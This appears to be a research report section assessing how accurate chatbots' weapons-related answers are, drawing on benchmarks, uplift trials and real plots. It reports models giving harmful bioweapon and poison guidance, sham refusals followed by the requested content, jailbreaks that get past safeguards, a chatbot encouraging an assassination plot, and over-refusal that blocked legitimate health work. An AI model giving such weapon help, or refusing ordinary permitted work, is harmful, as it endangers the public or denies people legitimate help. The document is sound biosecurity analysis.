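These replies are mostly about how complete the answers were and what people could find without a chatbot. Only Sanderford hinted that an answer might be wrong, and she didn't identify an error. The companies have an interest in playing the answers down, and pointing out specific mistakes would help someone correct them. The newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.

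The article also describes a 2023 demonstration in which Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen capable of mass killing. It gave instructions he judged accurate and identified the raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled biological pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. The demonstration showed that a chatbot of that time could help an expert identify and obtain the right materials. Nobody assembled the pieces, so it didn't test whether the rest of the instructions would have worked, and a novice couldn't have judged their accuracy.

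The transcripts are limited as evidence of how accurate chatbots usually are, because scientists who worry about AI chose conversations that had alarmed them. A dozen striking answers show what models can produce, but not how many dull or mistaken answers the same people received. The appraisals of attack manuals have a similar weakness. Smith found the manuals poor, but examined only texts that had already alarmed the public.

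### Why willingness to answer is a poor guide

Much safety testing counts how often a model complies with harmful requests. That count is useful for judging safeguards, but it doesn't distinguish correct answers from confident wrong ones. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 harmful requests and 20% of its answers are correct, while another answers 30 and 80% are correct. The first complies three times as often but gives 18 correct answers, while the second gives 24. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns that the compliance it measures doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

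Refusals can also mislead testers. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help and then supplied much of what the task required. A tester who read only the opening sentence would have recorded a refusal.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, separated the two measurements by making models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions that have an answer key. They chose these subjects because even a human grader needs considerable expertise to judge a weapon design. They found that answers obtained by getting past the refusals were markedly less accurate than the models' ordinary answers. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken.

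Because specialists are scarce and expensive, many testers have one language model grade another's answers. The grader may not know enough to judge them, a problem that Nikolić and colleagues call circular. The UK institute uses model graders for both its troubleshooting questions and its long procedures, and says that validating them remains a major part of its work. Persaud and colleagues found early signs that their automated grader matched human experts, but thought a firm conclusion would need a more rigorous study. The scores they compared were also based on a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. With such a list, a grader can spot a missing step more easily than a false statement that nobody anticipated.

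Folklore is a particular problem for automated grading because a grader trained on the same web pages may have learned the same errors. Suppose that out of 100 sets of instructions, 80 are sound, 10 contain a critical error the model invented and 10 contain one it learned from folklore. If the grader passes all the sound answers, catches nine of the invented errors and catches only two of the learned ones, it will rate 89 answers as sound, and eight of the nine errors it missed will be folklore. Adding a second grader with similar training wouldn't help much.

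OpenAI recently had a version of this problem with a test in a harmless area of biology. Models had to design DNA sequences, which were scored using another program's predictions instead of laboratory measurements. OpenAI retired the test partly because it would become harder to tell whether a higher score meant better biology or closer imitation of the other program's mistakes. The replacement tests use unpublished experimental data.

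Some rubrics already list points that an answer must not contain, as well as points that it must. SecureBio's World-Class Bio test, which has 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could answer, uses both lists. Experts could add the known mistakes in attack manuals to the list of forbidden points, so that even a grader that would otherwise accept those mistakes could check for them.

### Biology and the other fields

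Nearly all of this testing concerns biology. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests because biological attacks could be more severe than chemical ones, and that it uses the results to judge the risk in both fields. Every test in its list of biological and chemical evaluations is about biology. The UK institute does ask models chemistry questions, but they cover general knowledge and laboratory technique. The procedures it describes checking in a laboratory were biological.

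Computer security is easier to grade because a program either breaks in or doesn't, so no expert has to judge whether an answer looks right. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in a component of web browsers. The company suspects that the score is inflated, since the model may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another that it remembered. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a harder set involving real software and hardware, but it never succeeded against fully hardened targets.

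Public grading of models' answers about explosives, firearms or physical sabotage is hard to find. OpenAI publishes how often its models respond safely when asked about violence in general, but this again measures willingness to answer, not accuracy. The UK institute has found that safeguards are often much weaker outside biology, so people are more likely to get answers in the fields where outsiders know least about whether the answers are correct.

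Popular manuals and benchmarks cover nearly opposite subjects. Pita and Gunaratna observed that jihadist manuals hardly deal with biological agents, and explosives dominate the guides that researchers have counted. VCT draws on the knowledge of working virologists and leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a model can do very well on it without having to choose between a scientific paper and a manual. The high scores support one part of the case that models give sound instructions, because they show that models learn a great deal from specialists where specialists write most of the text, but they don't show what happens where amateurs have written much of it.

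Some of that expertise should carry over, since explosives and poisons follow ordinary chemistry, and a model that understands the chemistry might reject a recipe that contradicts it. ProtocolQA is the closest public test of that ability, because it requires the model to correct a faulty instruction. GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of the questions, even if every refusal is counted as a success. The errors were obvious and the procedures widely published. The model was also told in each question that the experiment had gone wrong, a warning that a chatbot doesn't get when someone simply asks it for instructions.

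## Trials in which people worked with and without a model

Researchers have run trials in which some people work with a language model and others don't. Unlike benchmarks, where nobody has to use the answers, these trials can show whether people notice a model's mistakes or act on them. Few of the trials were designed to count mistakes, so most of their evidence about mistakes comes from chat logs, notebooks and questionnaires.

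### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the largest laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt harmless procedures that resemble steps in making a virus. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that took part, it was unclear at the time whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

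The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had four hours of training in using language models, including advice on dealing with made-up answers.

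Participants received no biology training. They were told what to produce, but had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Those in the model group could use any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, with the safety classifiers switched off. These were the best models of mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and newer models have since overtaken them all.

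| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
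| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The core tasks are cell culture, molecular cloning and producing the virus. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and its result became significant when the researchers left out the 25 people who had quit or missed too many sessions, with success rates of 79.7% and 62.5%. Similar numbers of people dropped out of each group, but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so this result is only suggestive.

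The trial was less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the main result can't rule out a moderate one.

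The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that used the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that a person with a language model would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that language models help at all at 85.5%. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the tests they had planned in advance.

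Models seem to have helped people get started. A larger share of the people with models began each task, and that group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all but the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, counts 16 of 17 in its own summary.) People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

### Wrong materials, requested sooner

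Wrong answers also did the most visible damage in molecular cloning. Participants had to join pieces of DNA into larger rings, and before doing any lab work they had to choose the right pieces and reagents from lists. The models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, even though this step requires only the analysis of written sequences and no manual skill. People with a model submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

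The mistakes were more common than the trial's original coding implied. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. Of the 77 people with models, 60 had requested materials for the cloning task, and the original analysis judged that 56 of them had requested the correct ones. Since only 12 succeeded, this suggested that most people had the right information but failed at the laboratory work.

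However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed which pieces they had used. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count of 56.

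In the terms used earlier for failed plots, these 31 people had wrong information, though most had looked like cases of poor execution. If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the whole group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who can pick the right pieces may also be better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether those with a wrong plan would have failed anyway.

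These counts cover only the people with models, so on their own they don't show whether the models made anyone's choices worse. Some of the bad choices may also have come from the novices, who can leave out information the model needs or misread a correct answer. Rodriguez and colleagues did find that the models often gave incorrect advice and responded poorly to badly written prompts. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and are less sensitive to how the user asks. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, though a novice would still have to understand the advice and carry it out.

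Participants could find out that something was wrong by sending cloning products for sequencing, which they could do every day, with results within 24 hours. They also had unlimited attempts. Yet 27 people were still using the wrong pieces when they gave up or ran out of time. When an experiment fails, the cause could be the instructions or the person's own clumsiness, and a novice has good reason to suspect the clumsiness.

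The results also complicate the usual argument about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because a mentor traditionally teaches people to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. More than half of the internet-only group managed it, and the group with models did better. The models failed, however, at a choice that anyone could in principle make at a desk. A novice's failure in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that tacit knowledge was the obstacle, though this doesn't refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose examples involve producing weapons on a large scale.

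### Falling confidence

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' shortcomings rather than the difficulty of the work. The internet-only group was guessing about tools it couldn't use, and perhaps imagined better ones than the other group had.

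The cloning results suggest that many participants did not know which of the model's answers were wrong. Their confidence could have fallen because they were noticing mistakes, but a person can also conclude that a model is unreliable without being able to identify its errors.

Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This comparison slightly understates how helpful people found the models, because those who liked them could split their votes among several. Still, people with models used video a good deal, though they spent more time with the models than with any one website. A video shows what a healthy culture looks like and how an experienced person holds the equipment. It may also be easier to trust, since the viewer can watch the procedure work.

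Participants who used the models more weren't clearly more successful. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture. Neither the amount of text exchanged nor the number of pictures predicted success at cell culture. The estimates are imprecise, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

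The trial can tell us only so much about an actual attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials. They worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some of these, especially the cloning. These conditions made success easier than it would be for someone working alone in secret. But the participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study the subject outside the sessions, and had less to lose by quitting than a determined plotter would.

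### Questions answered at a computer

Models helped much more in a trial that involved no laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, gave novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people, most with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences, answered written questions, alternating between working with models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, were each assigned to one of these two conditions and typically did a single coding task.

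The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without a model and just over 17% with one, so the chance of a correct answer more than tripled. People with models still got most of the questions wrong, though the questions were difficult even for many specialists.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better than novices with models on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3%. Experts might have scored higher with equal time, since they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question while novices could take up to an hour and a half.

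The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, nearly double the score of the people using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical questions about biological research, the models scored 60.5% alone, and people with models scored 42.2%. But people with models did about as well as models alone on the pathogen test, and on a general test of very hard questions, they scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model alone at 21.1%.

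In one task, both groups received the published paper that contained the essential method, and having a model no longer gave an advantage. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that providing the paper meant participants had to read the right source rather than search for it. That fits Anthropic's forecast that a model would be useful for leading people to reliable information, since the models added little once everyone had the source. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, and some models refused to help.

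Refusals otherwise seldom hindered people with models, who gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards in 89.6% of cases. The models were from 2025, like those in the laboratory trial. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better than an average novice at getting answers. Nobody carried out any of the work, so the trial measured whether people could find correct answers, not whether they could use them.

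### Two smaller trials

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues described a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten novices tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless human protein, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model tended to do better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Incorrect answers delayed some participants, who also lacked basic laboratory skills.

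Ten people are too few to show anything but a very large effect. Even if four of five people with a model succeeded, compared with one of five without, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in ten. The pilot is more useful for its early observation, later repeated on a larger scale at Active Site, that wrong answers can slow novices down even when the model seems to help overall.

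For *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt tested people with more training, asking graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of a hypothetical biological threat outside their experience. Those who used a language model did slightly worse than those who didn't. The difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't prove that the model hurt their performance. But many of the problems came from participants believing facts that the model had invented.

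The participants were able biologists, but their training evidently didn't equip them to recognize the invented facts, which someone who knew the topic might have rejected at once. This matters for defining a novice, because a person with a doctorate in one branch of biology can be misled by a model's errors in another branch nearly as easily as someone with no degree.

### Attack plans on paper

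Other trials have addressed harmful know-how more directly by asking people to write plans for an attack, which specialists then graded. The grading can reveal a critical error in a plan if the graders recognise it. Participants didn't carry out their plans, so these trials don't test whether they could have followed a sound one.

Early results showed no clear benefit from using a model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND reported on 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, who planned biological attacks with or without a model. One model slightly lowered the plans' scores and another slightly raised them, but neither effect was statistically significant. The plans had major flaws that made success extremely unlikely. The models had their ordinary safeguards, and participants complained about refusals. A poor plan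 could therefore have resulted from wrong information or from a model's refusal to help.

OpenAI reduced that problem by using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes its trial with 50 experts who had doctorates and 50 students. Graders scored the answers out of ten for accuracy and for completeness. Experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness than those without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI didn't consider these differences statistically significant.

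If the pattern is real, the experts benefited more from the same technology. They might have asked better questions or discarded more of the bad answers, but the trial can't separate the two. The students' answers improved more in completeness than in accuracy, perhaps because the model gave them plenty to write down and they couldn't tell which parts were right. This explanation is a guess because the differences are so small.

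Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much. Anthropic's trials track this improvement more closely. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, published in March 2025, the company reported that novices with a model wrote somewhat better plans than novices without one, but even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. In trials later that year, participants benefited more from Claude Opus 4 when planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

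Anthropic has also tested biologists with doctorates. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, they scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, the company reported on 33 such biologists. The average score was 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. Graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Feasibility scores were also low in the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2.

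By 2026 the advantage of having a model had become hard to attribute to chance, at least for trained people doing written tasks. It is harder to say how fast that advantage grew, because the trials differ in their tasks, graders and safeguards, and Anthropic's trials switched from novices to scientists, who may be better at using a model.

An average score also doesn't show where a plan went wrong. A plan that earns 64% of the marks could be missing several minor details, or it could be nearly perfect except for one critical error. Raising the average from 0.37 to 0.64 might bring many plans close to working without making any of them work. A fairly small further improvement could then make several succeed at once, or the remaining errors could be the hardest to remove. Counts of critical errors would help distinguish these possibilities, but companies seldom publish them in detail.

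### Who notices a wrong answer

None of these trials directly measured how often people catch a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer and may not know what to ask next, while experts can judge the answers and work around the bad ones. This explanation of their results is plausible, but their trial included no experts for comparison.

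The confidence ratings in the study by Zhang and colleagues are the best numerical evidence. When people with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they scored only about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally certain people who had only the internet. The models therefore made people somewhat better judges of their own answers, but a novice who felt sure was still more likely to be wrong than right. People with models were also more confident overall, which could be dangerous for someone following a procedure in which one undetected mistake spoils the result.

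Among the people with models, 83.1% tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. When two models disagree, the user can tell that at least one answer is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because a second model might repeat the same mistake and make a novice more confident in it.

Checking a model's answers can also lower accuracy if the person can't tell good answers from bad. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. A cautious user rejects 30 of its answers at random and replaces them with their own, which are right 5% of the time, the rate for novices with only the internet. The user keeps 35 of the model's right answers and adds one or two, for a score of about 37%. This may partly explain why models often did better alone. In that study, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

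Deferring to a model helps when the model is right much more often than the user, as it was on most of these questions. But in the cloning task at Active Site, the models of the time were frequently wrong, and someone who trusted them completely would have gone into the laboratory with a plan that couldn't work. A novice has no reliable way to tell whether a model is accurate enough on a given task to defer to.

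Trained people probably notice more of a model's errors, but the evidence is indirect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the findings on laboratory uplift mixed, and suggests that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students. The scientist who asked Google's Deep Research for a virus protocol could tell that the answer wasn't entirely accurate, which an amateur might not have realised. But Esvelt's biologists believed invented facts about a subject they hadn't studied, so expertise seems to help people spot errors mainly in their own field.

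In the Active Site trial, people who had done more biology beforehand didn't benefit detectably more or less from the models, so a little experience may not make a difference. But nearly all the participants were close to the bottom of the experience scale, so the comparison was between novices and slightly more experienced novices. Both laboratory trials described here recruited novices, so neither can show how a trained scientist would have handled the same bad advice.

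Wrong answers could hinder misuse more than refusals do. Zhang and colleagues observed that people easily recognise a refusal and look for another way to get the information, while a plausible but misleading answer can make them more confident in an approach that won't work. They were discussing how developers might design safeguards, but the same would apply to unintended mistakes. The effect would last only until the user noticed the mistake, so it should be weakest against the trained people who could do the most with correct instructions.

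Researchers could measure this directly with harmless procedures. They would give novices and specialists the same answers, some with a planted critical error, and count how many errors each person found before starting work and how many only after an experiment had failed. To test folklore, they could plant some errors that also appear on popular websites, so that a novice who looked them up would find pages with the same error.

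## What is known of real users and plotters who asked chatbots

People planning real violence choose their own questions, unlike the volunteers in those trials, who had no wish to hurt anyone and worked on tasks the researchers set. Usually only the person asking and the AI company can see what the model replied. Newspapers, police investigations and interviews with former militants have made public a small part of these exchanges, which includes many questions but hardly any replies.

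### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, the newspaper's sources were current and former employees of the big AI labs, including OpenAI, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. Pearl thought the report strongly implied that the people asking were ordinary users, not testers. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

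People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that experts in biology and terrorism had later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". Neither Pearl nor the other outlets that summarised the report name the experts, or say how many exchanges they read or what share they judged accurate.

It's also unclear whether the experts meant that the statements were true or that someone who followed the instructions would have succeeded. None of the summaries mentions a laboratory test. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, it was OpenAI's employees who said that even high school biology students could follow some of the guides. That judgement is about how clear the guides were and doesn't establish that they were accurate.

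Other outlets lost some of these distinctions when they retold the story. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) opens by saying that hundreds of users asked and that the chatbot gave "detailed, workable answers". It adds only later that the experts' verdict applied to some of the responses, so a reader who stopped at the first paragraph would think it applied to all of them.

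A large share of the questions were about poisons, the subject on which experts found the worst folklore. Any accurate answers about poisons would be good evidence that ChatGPT wasn't just repeating recipes copied since the 1980s. But the accurate answers might all have been about pathogens, for which the popular manuals offer little to copy. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian summary, describes one user who received thorough guidance on making ricin and then expressed a wish to kill their parents. It doesn't report whether the guidance was correct.

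OpenAI told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It said it refers questions to the police when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. It banned these users but did not notify the authorities, which American law doesn't require it to do. In Pearl's account, OpenAI does not dispute the experts' verdict on accuracy.

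OpenAI seems to have changed its view of GPT-5's risk. In summer 2025 it internally flagged the model as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, The Decoder reports. Employees kept finding troubling answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, since this would block health researchers. Digi.no reports a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using to trace an outbreak on a cruise ship because it refused questions containing the word "pathogen".

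Not all of the hundreds of people who asked about poisons were plotting to use them. Some were presumably curious, some may have been writing fiction, and a few may have been testing the chatbot. CybersecAsia notes that people have made similar requests to other AI companies' systems, and that it is unclear whether they meant harm or were testing the systems. The user who mentioned killing their parents stands out because their motive appears in the conversation.

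### Suspects who consulted a chatbot

Police have linked a chatbot to a particular plot or attack in a few cases. The best-known cases from 2025 have much in common.

| Case | Subject of the questions | Are the answers public? | Published check of their accuracy | Court findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives and ammunition | OpenAI described them in general terms | None known | None; the suspect died |
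| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Explosives | No | None known | None about the bomber, who died |
| Gujarat, November 2025 | Materials for ricin and where to buy them | No | None known | None known; the account rests on investigators' allegations |

In Las Vegas, a serving American special forces soldier shot himself in a rented truck that exploded outside a hotel. The blast injured several people, but nobody else died. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing, and released some of them. *Emerging Patterns in AI-Assisted Domestic IED Construction* (2026), a brief by the private security firm Black Eagle Group, counts this as the first case in the United States of someone building a bomb with AI help. It adds that the FBI recorded the incident as a suicide or stunt, not terrorism.

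"Assistance" may be too strong a word, because the public record contains his questions but not the full replies. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. That addresses uplift but doesn't show that the information was accurate, since the faulty ricin recipe from the London flat was on the internet too. The soldier was also far from a novice, and his training may have taught him more about explosives than the chatbot did.

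The Palm Springs bomb exploded, wrecking part of a fertility clinic, injuring four people and killing the bomber. Federal prosecutors charged a man they accused of supplying the bomber with materials, and cited records from an AI chat application that showed the bomber researching explosives. They didn't name the application, so no company has had to answer for it. They also alleged that the two men had spent about two weeks experimenting together at the bomber's home. The accused man died in custody before trial.

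Since the bomb exploded, the bomber must have had sound enough information, which could have come from the chatbot, a website, the other man or his own experiments. If prosecutors are right about the experiments, he also had practice, which Kenney says online learners usually lack. He could have tested a wrong answer and discarded it.

In November 2025, the police anti-terrorism squad in Gujarat, India, announced that it had stopped a plot to poison large numbers of people. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) summarises a private assessment of the case. A doctor from Hyderabad, trained in China, allegedly tried to make ricin in his apartment, directed by a handler from Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. He is said to have used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot to look up materials and possible suppliers. Investigators concluded that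 he had not yet isolated the toxin.

The doctor's failure does not show that the chatbot was to blame or that chatbots give poor advice about poisons. The questions attributed to him were more about shopping than method, and he was arrested before anyone could see how far he would get. Amateurs also have a poor record with ricin. Alexe cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, mainly because the preparations were crude and impure. Given that record, another failure was to be expected even without a chatbot.

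In an older British case, a court did see what the chatbot wrote. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, and he later admitted a treason charge. Prosecutors presented messages in which a companion chatbot had responded warmly to his plan to kill the Queen. The replies encouraged him but taught him nothing technical, so there was no know-how to check for accuracy.

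Pearl thinks most of the sinister help that chatbots have allegedly given is general advice and encouragement rather than a major gain in ability. Pearl's example is Florida's investigation of OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, which NPR reported in April 2026. An investigation doesn't establish that a chatbot helped, and a shooting depends little on instructions.

### Boko Haram's AI units

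Organised groups can also be studied by interviewing members who defect or surrender. The most detailed study of this kind, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Islamist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people.

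They said both main factions of Boko Haram had set up specialist units that questioned AI systems, managed accounts and paid subscriptions, and passed advice to commanders. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Foreign jihadists ran training sessions, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that AI was used throughout 2024 and as late as mid-2025, so the models involved were much weaker than the current ones.

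In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), former members said they had used chatbots to identify captured weapons, fix faulty ones, improve bombs, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Several thought the advice was good. One told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Another said the advice had made explosions more powerful, and a third said it had led commanders to send 20 fighters where they would once have sent 200.

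These are users' impressions, and nobody has compared them with the chatbots' actual answers. According to HSToday, the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Members might also overrate the help. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to send questions to commanders or the AI unit, who passed back answers, so a fighter who says that the AI recommended something may be repeating what a commander said. The foreigners who taught the group to use chatbots belonged to networks that have also long passed on weapons skills, so the group could have learned to make better bombs from them instead. The interviews also couldn't include anyone killed by a wrong answer.

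Still, 27 people described similar uses in two rival factions, which is hard to dismiss. A group like this can tolerate bad advice better than a lone plotter can, because it has experienced bomb-makers who might recognise a mistake and enough territory to test things. Such a group may care less about whether a chatbot is right most of the time than about whether the chatbot's advice is right often enough to be worth testing.

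The New York Times reported in July 2026 that members of the group had asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles so that they could jump, practised a great deal, and then used them in a successful attack. Pearl says a reputable book on off-road riding would probably have helped just as much. The advice came from a legitimate field with plenty of good writing, so a model would probably get it roughly right.

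Reports of the study differ on when Juelich conducted the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. The later dates fit better with accounts of AI use in mid-2025. If those dates are right, some interviewees were recalling events from a year or more earlier.

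### Other groups

Juelich's account conflicts with an older view that extremists have been slow to take up AI. GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, has described their adoption of generative AI as slow and piecemeal, with relatively limited impact. One reason, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, is that groups often prefer simple methods because they are dependable. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

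Part of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers can see. Propaganda is meant to be public, so anyone studying extremists online will find a lot of AI-written propaganda and very little bomb-making advice, whatever the true proportions are. Interviews can reveal activity that never appears online. Juelich's account of the training has some support. Fortune (2025) reported that members of Congress had been told at a hearing that Islamic State and al-Qaeda were holding workshops to teach supporters to use AI.

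The number of known cases is growing. Broekaert and Webber (2025) report the increase in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, and by July 2026 the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism was tracking more than 30 public cases, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. But the number would grow even if chatbots were useless to plotters, because chatbot use is rising among people in general. If police investigate 50 plots a year and plotters use chatbots at the same rate as everyone else, a rise in that rate from 10% to 40% would increase the number of plots involving chatbots from 5 to 20, even if no plot became more dangerous.

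Tech Against Terrorism has also tried to assess the help itself by sending almost 2,500 prompts, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 leading models. It found that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker "usable uplift". Open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reported the one-third figure as a share of *chatbots*, which is a different claim, since every model might have helped with some requests and refused others.

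This test comes closer than a count of plots to measuring the quality of the help, but it can't measure uplift because it had no internet-only group. Each prompt was also a single message, whereas Boko Haram's AI units could ask follow-up questions and, by their own account, bring in outside trainers when a system refused.

AI companies know more than any of these researchers, but they publish selectively. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had identified and disrupted attempts to use one of its models for "malicious activity" that could support the development of biological weapons (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). Stopping the attempts reflects on the company's safeguards, but the users might already have received correct answers, wrong ones or none at all.

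### Why so few answers are public

A conversation becomes public when police seize a phone, an employee talks to a reporter or a former militant agrees to an interview. Each of these sources favours certain cases. Seized phones belong to people who attacked or were caught. Employees who leak are worried, and naturally pass on the answers that worried them most. The scientists who gave The New York Times their transcripts chose them in a similar way. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe, got nonsense and gave up would not appear in any of these sources unless the company flagged the account.

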